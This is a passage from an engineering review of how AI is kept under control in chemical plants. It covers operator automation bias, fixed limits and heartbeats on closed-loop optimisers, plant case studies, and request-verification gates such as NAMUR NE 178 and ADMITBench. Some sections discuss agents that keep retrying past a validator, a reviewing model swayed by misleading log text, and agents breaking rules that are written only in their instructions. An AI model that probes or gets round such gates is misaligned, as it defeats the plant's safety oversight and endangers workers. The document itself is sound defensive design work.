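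Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Experienced plant operators would probably also make fewer of these errors than students, but still make some.

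The effort needed to reject AI advice also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A control room would create the same problem if operators could accept advice with one click but had to write a reason for refusing it.

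### Losing the skill to run the plant by hand

The case for keeping AI advisory depends on operators being able to manage without it. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about the process industries, pointed out the irony that a more advanced control system may make the human operator's contribution more crucial. Automation takes over the ordinary work, so operators are left with the situations its designers could not handle and get less practice in dealing with them. The agencies likewise warn in their guidance that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

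Manzey and colleagues looked for this effect by removing the aid for the last part of the experiment. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start. The group whose aid had done the repairs did slightly worse than at the start. The researchers call this evidence weak, and it followed only two hours with the aid, so we cannot conclude much from it about operators who have relied on one for five years. It does suggest that advisory AI has an advantage over supervised AI, because acting by hand keeps people in practice, even if it may not help them catch errors.

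### What could make approval stronger

Defenders of keeping AI advisory can reply that the people in these experiments had little training and worked under time pressure, and that a plant can give its operators more training and more time.

Training helps if it includes the kinds of failure operators will need to catch. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports an experiment in which 24 people trained on a process simulation, some of them with an aid that missed faults. Those people later overlooked fewer faults when the aid stayed silent, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others did. A plant that wants operators to reject bad advice should therefore include wrong diagnoses in their training, because practice with missed faults doesn't seem to carry over.

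Operators also need measurements that do not pass through the AI. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For example, the AI might recommend 154 °C when scale has built up in the reactor's jacket. If a clean jacket holds 150 °C with the cooling valve half open and the scaled one needs it 80% open, an operator who sees the valve position beside the recommendation has a reason to refuse it.

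That example also shows a limit of the reply. Once engineers know that a valve more than 70% open is a reason to refuse, they can program the rule into the control layer, where it will apply at any hour. A person's contribution is knowledge of conditions that no rule or signal covers, such as an odd smell near the pump or a maintenance crew working beside the tank.

Checking also takes time. If a proper check takes five minutes, an operator who does nothing else can check at most twelve recommendations an hour. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, therefore recommends manageable workloads for human reviewers and supporting evidence for each AI flag.

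Even with these measures, people may not improve on the AI. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a paper on time pressure, reports two experiments in which people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In such cases, people make more errors by overruling good advice than they prevent by catching bad advice.

### Whether the reliability argument still holds

The agencies judged the language models of 2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. The claim that models invent facts too often for critical work may no longer be true of the best ones, at least for familiar faults with good data. But the agencies' concern about delay and ISA's point about the lack of an assurance regime do not depend on how capable the model is. Simulations from 2026 also give some reason for doubt, since even the better agents in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests did not prevent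 every plant stop.

Better models may also make operator approval a weaker safeguard. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices are more likely to stop checking a system when it is highly reliable. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and operators catch 57% of its errors, so that 4.3% of its recommendations do harm. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and operators catch only 10% of its errors, 0.9% of its recommendations do harm. The plant is safer, but the operator's approval contributes almost nothing to that safety.

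Language models might add to the problem because they write fluently. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent written recommendation makes people less likely to think of an alternative, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model still showed automation bias when the model was wrong.

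Plants could settle much of this by having the AI record its advice without showing it to anyone. Engineers would later compare the advice with what happened, counting false warnings and missed events as well as successes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of recommendations in abnormal situations are wrong, a plant would need about 300 such situations in a row without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A unit with one serious upset a month would take 25 years to collect that many, so companies would have to pool their records or rely partly on simulators.

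Measuring the operators requires a different test, in which a plant's own staff work on a realistic simulator and some of the recommendations are deliberately wrong. Such a test is practical, since the Center for Operator Performance has already studied alarm management by putting actual operators on a detailed simulator of an ethylene plant, according to Chemical Processing. In daily operation, supervisors could also watch for signs that operators have become careless about checking recommendations. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) identified some measures of operator behaviour that predict whether someone will respond correctly to an alarm.

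The most useful test would compare operators alone, operators with AI advice, and the AI alone on the same faults. If the AI alone did best, the plant would need another reason to keep the approval step, such as making sure operators can still run the unit when the AI is down.

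## The case for closed-loop AI inside fixed limits

Manzey and colleagues found that people often accept wrong advice from an automated aid, but a limit in the control system applies to every request whether or not anyone is paying attention. Some engineers therefore hold that AI can be allowed to write set points, or even move valves, if simple deterministic logic limits every change. Deterministic logic always produces the same output from the same inputs, so an engineer can work out in advance how it will respond to a bad request, and then test that response.

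Supporters of this view have to show that the limits work and that the plant can tolerate anything the limits allow, but not that the AI is always right. The plant's tolerance is harder to show than it seems, because two values can each be within limits and still be unsafe together.

Closed-loop AI also saves operators the labour of approving each adjustment. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators at the ENEOS Materials distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. That is nearly 100 rounds of adjustment a day, and an operator who had to approve each one would save little work. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company, said in 2026 that it had felt able to drop the approval step because "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

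### From request to valve

The plant's controller enforces the limits, and the AI has no permission to change them. Engineers developed most of these limits before the current wave of AI, for supervisory computers that send set points to ordinary control loops. Many controllers include them as standard settings.

The controller first rejects any requested value that is missing, out of date or outside a plausible range. For the example reactor, that range might be 135 to 165 °C, so the controller would reject a request for 175 °C and keep the loop at its present set point.

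Measurements also need validity checks, since an optimiser that relies on a stuck thermometer can send a plausible but wrong request. Warning signs include an impossible value, a sudden jump, or a reading that hasn't changed at all for an hour. Some equipment holds the last usable value when an input goes bad. ManualsLib's *Pr 5350*, an instrument manual, describes doing this for one type of input to stop the output from jumping. Holding a value works for a few seconds, but after ten minutes a held temperature can be as misleading as a stuck sensor, so engineers also need a time limit after which the loop stops using the AI.

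A usable request then goes through the clamp, a pair of high and low limits:

r_c = min(max(r, 145), 155)

Here r is the requested temperature and r_c is the value that the clamp passes on. A request for 162 °C becomes 155 °C, and one for 140 °C becomes 145 °C. Clamping suits an optimiser that requests temperatures a few degrees outside the limits. Without the validity check it would be dangerous, because it would turn a request for 1,500 °C, caused by a misplaced decimal point, into a steady 155 °C and hide the fault.

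The rate-of-change limit caps how quickly the set point moves towards r_c. If the set point jumped from 150 to 155 °C, the error would change by 5 °C at once, and a controller with a gain of 5 points per degree would close the cooling valve by 25 points. At 0.5 °C a minute, the same change takes ten minutes, so an operator can stop it partway. A Fisher instrument manual defines the set point in force as the value left after both kinds of limit are applied.

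For an AI that moves the cooling valve directly, engineers can use an override selector instead. A second, conventional controller calculates its own valve opening from the tank temperature, and the selector uses whichever opening is larger:

u = max(u_AI, u_override)

Suppose the override requires the valve to be open at least 10 percentage points for every degree above 155 °C. If the AI sets the valve to 20%, it stays at 20% as long as the tank is below 157 °C. At 160 °C the override opens the valve to 50%, and at 165 °C it opens it fully, five degrees before the trip. The AI can cool more than the override requires but never less. The selector still depends on a correct temperature reading, and it cannot cool the tank if the cooling water has failed.

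None of these limits detects an AI that has stopped working, because its last request may look normal. A heartbeat, a regular signal that the AI is still running, solves this. Suppose the optimiser recalculates every ten seconds and adds one to a counter each time. The controller restarts a timer whenever the counter changes, and stops following the AI if 30 seconds pass without a change. Similarly, the controller described in a manual reproduced on ManualsOnline switches from remote mode to automatic control if the supervisory computer does not write a good value within a set time. The calculation itself has to generate the counter, because a separate communications program would keep the heartbeat going after the optimiser had frozen. Even then, a heartbeat only shows that the AI is running, and an optimiser that no longer tracks the process can keep sending one.

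Operators can also disconnect the AI with a switch that works even if the AI's computer does not respond. The AI should stay disconnected until a person reconnects it. Otherwise, a faulty optimiser that keeps restarting could push the reactor's operating conditions up and down for hours.

### Handing over without a jump

After a lost heartbeat or a disconnection, the loop returns to its fallback, here conventional control at 150 °C. If the AI was only writing set points, the PI controller has kept running and only the source of its set point changes. The handover is harder if the AI was moving the valve directly, because the PI controller has been idle and its calculated output may be far from the valve's actual position.

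Suppose the AI is holding the valve at 62% with the tank at 151 °C. The PI controller starts from its usual 50% and adds 5 points for the 1 °C error. If its integral term has been accumulating that error for an hour, with a time constant τ of ten minutes, it adds another 30 points. The valve would then jump from 62% to 85% when the PI controller takes over.

Bumpless transfer prevents this by setting the integral term so that the controller's first output equals the valve's present position:

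integral contribution = 62 − 50 − 5 = 7 points

The valve stays at 62%, and the controller then adjusts it gradually.

Some controllers also make the set point follow the measured temperature while they are in manual, an option that ManualsOnline describes alongside bumpless transfer. This avoids a jump, but the loop will then hold whatever temperature the AI left. To return to 150 °C, engineers have to program that fallback value and a ramp towards it.

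### A request for 162 °C

The optimiser below writes only set points. It starts with the reactor at 150 °C and asks for 162 °C.

| Time | AI's request | Set point in force | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 162 °C | 150 °C | The clamp passes 155 °C and the ramp begins |
| 5 min | 162 °C | 152.5 °C | The ramp is half complete |
| 10 min | 162 °C | 155 °C | The set point reaches the clamp |
| 25 min | None | 155 °C | The heartbeat stops |
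| 25.5 min | None | 155 °C | The timer runs out and the fallback takes over |
| 35.5 min | None | 150 °C | The return ramp ends |

Without the clamp, the loop's setpoint would have been 162 °C, which is above the 160 °C operating limit and one degree below the alarm, so a small overshoot would have set off the alarm. At 155 °C the tank is 15 degrees below the trip, so the bad request puts no demand on the operator or the SIS, as long as the jacket can hold that temperature.

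The return could be faster, because a lower temperature is usually safer, but a slow ramp also helps avoid overcooling the tank, which can let reactant build up.

### A limit the AI doesn't know about

Suppose the heartbeat had not stopped and the optimiser had no feedback that the clamp had cut its request. Because the yield is still below target, the optimiser raises its request by 0.5 °C every five minutes. After half an hour the request is 165 °C, while the set point remains at 155 °C.

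Then the feed changes and the reactor should run cooler. The optimiser lowers its request at the same pace, but the set point doesn't move until the request has fallen from 165 to 155 °C, which takes 20 steps, or an hour and 40 minutes. Control engineers call this windup. Schneider Electric's *FB_PID Function Block* describes the ordinary version, in which the controller's integral term keeps growing after a valve reaches the end of its travel.

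A second danger during that time is that an engineer may raise the clamp to 160 °C for an unrelated reason. The set point would then start climbing at once, even though nobody had made a new request.

The remedy is to send the limited value back to the optimiser. Fisher's manual describes a signal that gives the supervisory computer the set point after limiting, so that it can correct its calculation. The optimiser then starts its next step from 155 °C, and its first reduction immediately moves the set point towards 154.5 °C.

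A learning system's training data also needs to include the value applied after limiting. If the log records 162 °C as the action when the plant ran at 155 °C, the optimiser may wrongly learn that 162 °C is harmless, which would make the next version more likely to output it.

Some suppliers also train the AI to keep away from the limits. A speaker in Chemical Processing's podcast episode *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* describes coding the boundaries into training as a penalty. This should make the AI push against the limits less, but the clamp is still needed.

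### Data centres and commercial buildings

Google was an early user of closed-loop AI inside limits, which it used to cool its data centres. From 2016 an AI system had recommended settings to the operators, who told its developers that applying them took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that replaced it. Every five minutes, a cloud-based system read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of many possible actions and sent its choice to the data centre. The local control system checked that choice against its own limits before acting on it.

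This was one of eight safeguards. The system also discarded low-confidence actions and switched to a neutral state if it broke a safety constraint. Operators could override it at any time, and control then passed smoothly to the site's ordinary rules. Over nine months, the gain in cooling efficiency over pre-AI performance grew from 12% to about 30%. DeepMind and Google chose to keep the AI within a narrower range than they might have, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

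A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives a better comparison. It reports three-month tests of a similar system on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic, run with Trane, a supplier of building controls. The AI and Trane's conventional rules ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, so these are developers' results too, but the engineers had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

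The AI had to keep its actions within 59 limits, such as a range of 40 to 52 °F for the chilled-water set points. It was certain to meet these because it excluded any action that would break one. Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as the temperature of the water that reached the building. Meeting these depended on predictions, so the researchers could not guarantee it. The AI broke them about as often as conventional rule-based control did.

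Control returned to the conventional rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. In some cases it found none because some of the limits contradicted each other. The researchers had to work with Trane to find the conflicts and relax the limits involved. The fallback therefore also handled mistakes in the limits themselves.

One episode shows why a plant may need limits on both set points and measured values. The water supplied to the building was not supposed to exceed 45 °F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so a chiller set point of 45 °F produced water at 43 °F. The AI learned to request a set point of 47 °F, which brought the water to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. A clamp at 45 °F on the set point would have blocked this harmless request. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same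 request would have produced water at 47 °F, and without the clamp, only a limit on the measured temperature would have caught it.

Overheating a shopping centre is much less serious than causing a runaway reaction. Neve, in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, argues that process control must be deterministic and that a probabilistic guess is unacceptable when a plant handles exothermic reactions or high-pressure hydrocarbons. Fixed limits answer part of this objection, since the AI can only guess within a range that engineers have chosen, but the objection still applies within that range. In the building trials, the AI picked an action partly at random about 5% of the time to learn from the result. At one decision every five minutes, that makes around 14 small experiments a day on an occupied building. An owner could switch this off for a reactor, but the researchers found the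 varied data from AI control more useful for training than the much larger record from the conventional rules.

### A distillation column in Japan

The ENEOS Materials column better represents the hazards of a chemical plant. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant during the 35-day trial in January and February 2022.

Yokogawa (2022) describes 18 months of work that ended with the trial. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then checked what it would have done, first using past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then using live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The companies let the AI control the valves only after this review.

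Sakura said rule-based limits constrained the AI once it was in control. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could stop the AI, and the companies had planned what to do if it malfunctioned. During the 35 days, nobody had to take over and the column made no off-specification product. Sakura told the 2026 conference that the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sells the technology, organised the conference and sponsored Control Global's article about the talk.

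Yokogawa measured the 40% saving in steam against only the steam previously used to keep the liquid level steady under manual control. The figure doesn't show what the AI would save on a column that conventional control already handles well, and ENEOS Materials deliberately avoided such columns.

It is also unclear how long any one version of the AI has been in service. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Most of the long record therefore probably comes from a revised model.

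A clean record only puts an upper limit on the rate of takeovers. If takeovers happen at random, 35 days without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to one every 12 days. Four years without one would lower that limit to one every 16 months. That is good performance for a controller, but a demand on the safety system every 16 months would still be too frequent for some hazards.

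Conventional controllers had never managed this column's two valves, so when operators stop the AI, they presumably have to move the valves by hand again. After four years they may be out of practice, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. A plant in this position could run the column manually for one shift a month, which would use more steam but help operators stay able to take over.

### Larger plants

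ENEOS has gone further at its Kawasaki refinery, using AI developed with Preferred Networks, a Japanese technology company. The AI has run a butadiene extraction unit there since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). In January 2024 it also began continuously operating a crude distillation unit (ENEOS, 2024). It monitors 24 key operating factors on that unit and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). Fixed limits are harder to set for 13 valves than for two because there are many more combinations of valve settings. If each valve had just two settings, two valves would have four combinations and 13 would have 8,192.

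The clearest example from 2025 is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents control a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. A liquid amine absorbs the gases, and steam drives them off so that the plant can reuse the amine. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators intervene much less often. These are the supplier's initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The companies introduced the agents in three phases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that engineers tested in simulation how the agents behaved near their limits, and that the plant's interlocks stayed intact.

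Evidence from the newest products is thinner. The Borouge trial of Honeywell's platform took place in live production, but *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) lists only potential gains, including up to 20% more efficiency. The announcement does not describe any limits on what the AI may do. Honeywell planned to start selling the platform in the third quarter of 2026. In *Catalysis 2026* (2026), from the refining magazine PTQ, the supplier Imubit describes agents that send new set points to refinery units every few minutes while respecting safety and equipment constraints. The Chinese supplier SUPCON also markets closed-loop optimisation, according to ManufacturingTomorrow (2026).

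Some large companies are moving more slowly. The German chemical maker Evonik began a trial of Imubit's technology in Singapore in April 2026. The trial is advisory so that the companies can assess the results before considering further steps (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). At two other Evonik sites, in Marl and Antwerp, AI models recommend operating conditions that staff review before making changes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that average daily steam use on one process fell 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. Automatic transfer of the results to the control system is still in development. In a separate project with Siemens, Evonik plans to start new functions in advisory mode and then allow closed-loop actions "within defined safety boundaries", according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous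 Control in a Chemical Plant?*.

Advisory AI and closed-loop AI are often two stages of one project. The six months of manual entry at ENEOS Materials were a trial of advisory AI, and they gave the company a reason to trust closed-loop AI beyond what a simulator alone could have provided.

### Counting how often the limits act

The published accounts of the Google, Trane, ENEOS Materials and Fadhili systems all report savings. None gives the number of requests the limits changed, heartbeats that failed or times control went back to the fallback. Luo and colleagues mention that the building system sometimes disconnected their AI, but don't say how often. Their AI made up to about 13,000 decisions at each site, so even a rough count would have been informative.

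Without a count of how many of those decisions the limits changed, nobody can estimate from these trials how much the limits reduced risk. If they had changed 2,000, the AI would have depended on them constantly, and a single mistake in a limit could have caused harm within days. If they had changed 13, safe operation would have been mostly due to the AI. A count of zero could mean either that the AI behaved very well or that the limits were so wide that they would have allowed almost anything.

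A plant can collect this evidence with little extra work, because the controller already compares each request with the value it passes on and can log every difference. To test a limit that has never acted, engineers can send a false request for 162 °C and confirm that the set point stops at 155 °C, or unplug the AI's computer and time the return to 150 °C. The log is also useful after retraining. If the old model hit the clamp twice a month and the new one hits it twice a day, engineers have a reason to disconnect the new model and investigate, even though the reactor has never gone above 155 °C.

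## The case for checking every AI request before the plant executes it

A clamp turns a request for 162 °C into 155 °C regardless of who sent it or what the plant is doing. Some engineers want a stricter arrangement, called request verification, for software outside the control system, such as a cloud optimiser or a language-model agent. They think this software should never write a value into the plant, but should submit a request and let a program that belongs to the plant decide whether to carry it out.

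The AI may have the better model of yields and energy prices, but the plant has the current valve positions, the active alarms and the owner's rules. The owner can also replace the AI without changing the gate that checks its requests. The drawback is that engineers have to write rules for every type of request, and the gate refuses anything they didn't anticipate.

### One way out and one way in

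The most detailed version comes from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry. *NE 175 is newly published* (2020) announced NAMUR's Open Architecture, which sends production data to monitoring and optimisation software over a second channel and leaves the existing automation unchanged. The measurements leave through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. This resembles the push-based data flow that the security agencies recommended in December 2025. *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) added a security gateway between the automation and the monitoring and optimisation software.

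NAMUR recommendation NE 178, dated 10 March 2025, covers the checking of requests that outside software sends to a plant, which it calls Verification of Request. *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps for this. The table applies them to a demonstration from *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich), in which outside software sends a plant a request to shut off the water supply to a tank.

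| Step | What the plant does | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Checks who sent the request and what they may ask for | The sender presents a certificate |
| Request verification | Checks the request against the owner's rules | The sender may ask only to open or close the inlet |
| Mapping | Finds the control points to change | The inlet valve's switch, to "closed" |
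| Propagation | Holds the request in a queue | Not included |
| Acceptance | Checks that the plant is ready | No staff need to be present, so it is |
| Mapping verification | Checks the new values | The water level must be high enough |

The tank has an inlet valve and an outlet valve, and its own controller switches them to keep the level between a minimum and a maximum, say 20 and 80 litres. The owner allows the inlet to close only if the level is above the midpoint, here 50 litres, so that the tank has a reserve if the supply never returns.

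When the tank holds 62 litres, the software closes the inlet and then the outlet, and reports to the sender that it has implemented the request. It closes the outlet as well because the tank would otherwise drain to the level at which its own controller reopens the inlet. The software refuses the request when the tank holds 41 litres. Each program logs the messages it sends and receives.

A fixed limit could not make this distinction, because "closed" is a normal position for the valve. The 70% valve rule for the reactor's scaled jacket would work the same way.

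The demonstration assumes a valve always moves when the software sends a command. Real valves can stick, so a plant's gate should report success only after a position sensor or a flow reading confirms the change.

### What changed after the draft

Pakala and Diedrich worked from a 2022 article about NE 178, which was then still a draft. The journal version of their paper, *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (2025), appeared five weeks before the date of the published recommendation.

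The earlier and later accounts clearly differ only on propagation. Zhao and colleagues include it among the steps of the published text and criticise the water-tank model for omitting it, but a notice of the published recommendation from Valve World Expo lists only the other five steps. NAMUR may have added propagation after the draft, or the writers may count the steps differently.

The plant can change while a request waits in the queue. For example, the tank may hold 62 litres when a request arrives but only 41 when it reaches the front. Zhao and colleagues' system performs acceptance and mapping verification after the queue, so both use current readings. It also calculates relative changes, such as an increase of 30%, only at that point.

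### Eight requests to a laboratory plant

Zhao and colleagues put all six steps on one industrial computer and connected it to a modular laboratory plant. They criticise an earlier design for running the checks on a public cloud, which exposed the checks themselves to attack.

The tests covered one valid case and seven faulty ones. The valid request set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute, and the system carried it out. The system rejected a request from an unknown user and one from an operator whose role covered flow rates but not motor speed. It also rejected a request with no description, one of an undefined type, one made while key staff were absent, and one with a value out of range. In the remaining test, the queue was empty, and the system reported that there was no request to fetch.

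These tests show that each check works on a case designed to trigger it. Plant operators sent the requests by hand, so the tests don't measure how often an AI's request would be complete, authorised, within range and still wrong.

The sample rules also show how much depends on the person who writes them. The stirrer rule limits speed to 2,000 rpm but sets no minimum, so it would allow a request for 0 rpm. In an exothermic reactor, a stopped stirrer can let unreacted material build up. The writer can add a minimum in one line, but only after recognizing that the rule needs one.

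Another sample rule allows changes only while the equipment is idle. This suits a modular plant between recipes, but it would block every request from an optimiser for a continuously running reactor. The reactor's owner might instead require that no alarms are active and nobody is working on the cooling system.

A refusal message can help an intruder who has taken over the AI. In the laboratory test, one message stated that key personnel were not present, from which an intruder could learn that nobody was watching. According to Valve World Expo, NE 178 describes feedback that informs the sender without revealing internal information about the plant. But if the gate gives no reason, an AI that has not been compromised cannot correct its request.

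Industry has not yet fully put NE 178 into practice, according to Zhao and colleagues, and most existing implementations are proprietary products from companies such as ABB and Emerson. PI's *Call for Experts* seeks specialists for a new working group on the subject, run with NAMUR and the German industry association ZVEI.

### Gates from Siemens and Argonne

Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* describes software that checks AI suggestions before they reach the PLCs in factories and other automated sites. It passes on a suggestion only if the machine's current state, its interlocks, the permissions and the plant's own rules all allow it. The software also resolves conflicts between AI systems, and engineers test each model update on a virtual version of the equipment before deploying it. These functions go beyond the six steps of NE 178, which deal with one request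 at a time. However, the source is a product page and gives no test results to support Siemens' promise that AI will never compromise safety.

Scientific facilities face a similar problem with agents that operate instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It proposes a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, which runs on EPICS software. The gateway would expose only listed signals, read-only by default, and engineers would open write access to individual signals when a task required it. The gateway could also log the agent's traffic and limit how often the agent sends commands.

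This gateway is simpler than NE 178 and should be harder to get around. It would apply whatever program the agent runs, and the agent could not remove it by rewriting its own code. But it would control only access to a signal, not the value sent. If the reactor's temperature set point were open for writing, the gateway would let through a value of 175 °C. Du and colleagues therefore also want limits on values and on combinations of instrument states, preferably in firmware or the control system itself.

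### Agents that try again

A language-model agent can read why its proposal was rejected and propose something else. Vyas and Mercangöz, whose simulated plant tests were described earlier, also developed an approach that uses this ability. A validator checks the agent's proposed action, and a reprompter returns any objection to the agent and asks for a new proposal. On the example reactor, an agent might propose closing the cooling valve to 10% to save water. The validator would reject this because the tank is already at 156 °C, and the agent might then propose leaving the valve where it is.

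*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems from the same researchers. One tests actions on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant. Another plans the recovery as moves between a fixed set of plant states, and leaves continuous adjustments to a controller with set bounds. A third combines fixed rules with a check that the plant can physically follow the action, and has a limited fallback if the plant cannot.

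The agents in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant also had a validation step, and with three of the four language models they prevented more than half of the plant stops. But the baseline was no intervention, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the agents' good decisions from that of the validator's refusals. Running the same agents on the same faults with the validator switched off would show how much the validator contributed.

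Retries also take time. During a fault, the plant may need a good action quickly as well as a gate that can stop bad ones. If the agent needs 30 seconds for each proposal, four refusals use up two of the seven minutes between the reactor's alarm and its trip.

### When the diagnosis is right and the action is wrong

Misra and three colleagues, including Vyas and Mercangöz, released ADMITBench in August 2026 to test whether the actions that language models recommend are acceptable. The test turns each answer into a record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and other details. A program then checks the record against a plant profile, a set of files that describe one plant's equipment, hazards and procedures.

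What counts as acceptable depends on the AI's authority:

- **A0, advisory:** the AI may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling for help, but may not issue a command to the plant.
- **A1, supervised:** it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve.
- **A2, constrained autonomous:** it may propose actions from a defined set, within the operating envelope.

The AI's authority can shrink during an incident, for example if a sensor becomes unreliable, but a justification generated by the model cannot expand it.

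Each record then has to pass five hard gates. The failures in the table are invented examples for the reactor.

| Gate | What it checks | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | It names a valve that doesn't exist |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | It relies on a flow meter that the plant has flagged as faulty |
| T2 | The AI understands the hazard well enough to justify the action | It overlooks the heat of reaction |
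| T3 | Authority and procedure permit the action | An advisory AI issues a command |
| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable over a set period | The action comes too late to keep the tank below 170 °C |

A record that fails any of these gates gets no score. Records that pass get a weighted average, with 15% for evidence, 15% for understanding the hazard, 20% for admissibility, 30% for consequences and 20% for usefulness. Without the gates, an action that scored zero for admissibility and full marks for everything else would get 80%, and might rank above a permitted but less efficient action.

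The main failure ADMITBench tests for is a correct diagnosis followed by an inadmissible action. For example, a model might recognise that the reactor has lost cooling but recommend adjusting the valve until the faulty flow meter shows the right number. That action fails at T1 despite the correct diagnosis. Another model might be unable to identify the fault and so recommend holding the feed steady and calling the supervisor. If the plant's procedures call for that response, the second model passes, even though a test of diagnosis alone would rank it below the first.

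T1 also covers the sensor readings behind a request, which the six steps of NE 178 do not. A request for 152 °C looks the same at NE 178's gate whether the AI based it on a working thermometer or a stuck one. A plant could require each request to list the readings behind it, and refuse any request that depends on a flagged sensor.

ADMITBench is an offline test and doesn't check requests in a running plant. It covers only two plant profiles, a cooled stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. Misra and colleagues published no model scores with it, so it doesn't yet show how often language models make this mistake. Its test cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to pass them.

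### Fixed rules or a second model

The gates described so far rely mainly on rules that engineers write in advance. An owner could instead have a second language model review each request. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) argue for using rules, which they call symbolic guardrails, wherever possible.

One study examined the requirements for three agents: an airline booking assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The share that rules could enforce ranged from 60% for the medical records assistant to 94% for the in-car assistant.

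Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with the requirements written only in their instructions. Depending on the task and model, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of runs. On the airline tasks, the rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. With the rules in program code, the rate was necessarily zero, because the code blocks any action that would break one.

The rules did not make the agents less useful. The car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with the rules and 59% without them. The other agents also did slightly better with the rules, though some of those gains could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a clear reason helps the agent find an acceptable way to do the task. This supports the reprompting approach and means that a plant may lose some performance if it hides its reasons for refusing a request from the AI.

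Today's models are stronger than GPT-5 and would probably break fewer rules, but an optimiser that sends a request every five minutes sends 288 a day, and even a 1% error rate would make about three of them bad. If a simple comparison can stop all the bad requests, there is little reason to rely on a model's judgement.

The other 26% of requirements are harder, and include a ban on making up information and rules that depend on common sense. A plant has similar cases. For example, if the shift log mentions a crew working beside the tank, a second model could read the entry and flag a change that would pass every numerical rule.

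The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, and misleading text in the log could cause it to approve a bad request. Retries add to the risk. If the second model misses 5% of harmful requests at random, an agent that makes five harmful proposals in a row has a 23% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request as long as the plant's state has not changed.

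Hong and colleagues did not compare a second-model check with the rules, so their study doesn't show which would catch more errors. A plant can use both if it lets the second model block requests but never approve one that the rules have blocked. The second model can then only make the gate stricter, and its mistakes reduce production rather than safety, except when it blocks an action the plant urgently needs.

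Rules also require someone to specify exactly what the AI must not do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that 61% had no stated requirements and another 24% had only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Plants have an advantage because many of the requirements in their hazard studies and operating procedures are already written as numbers.

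### Acceptable requests that are harmful together

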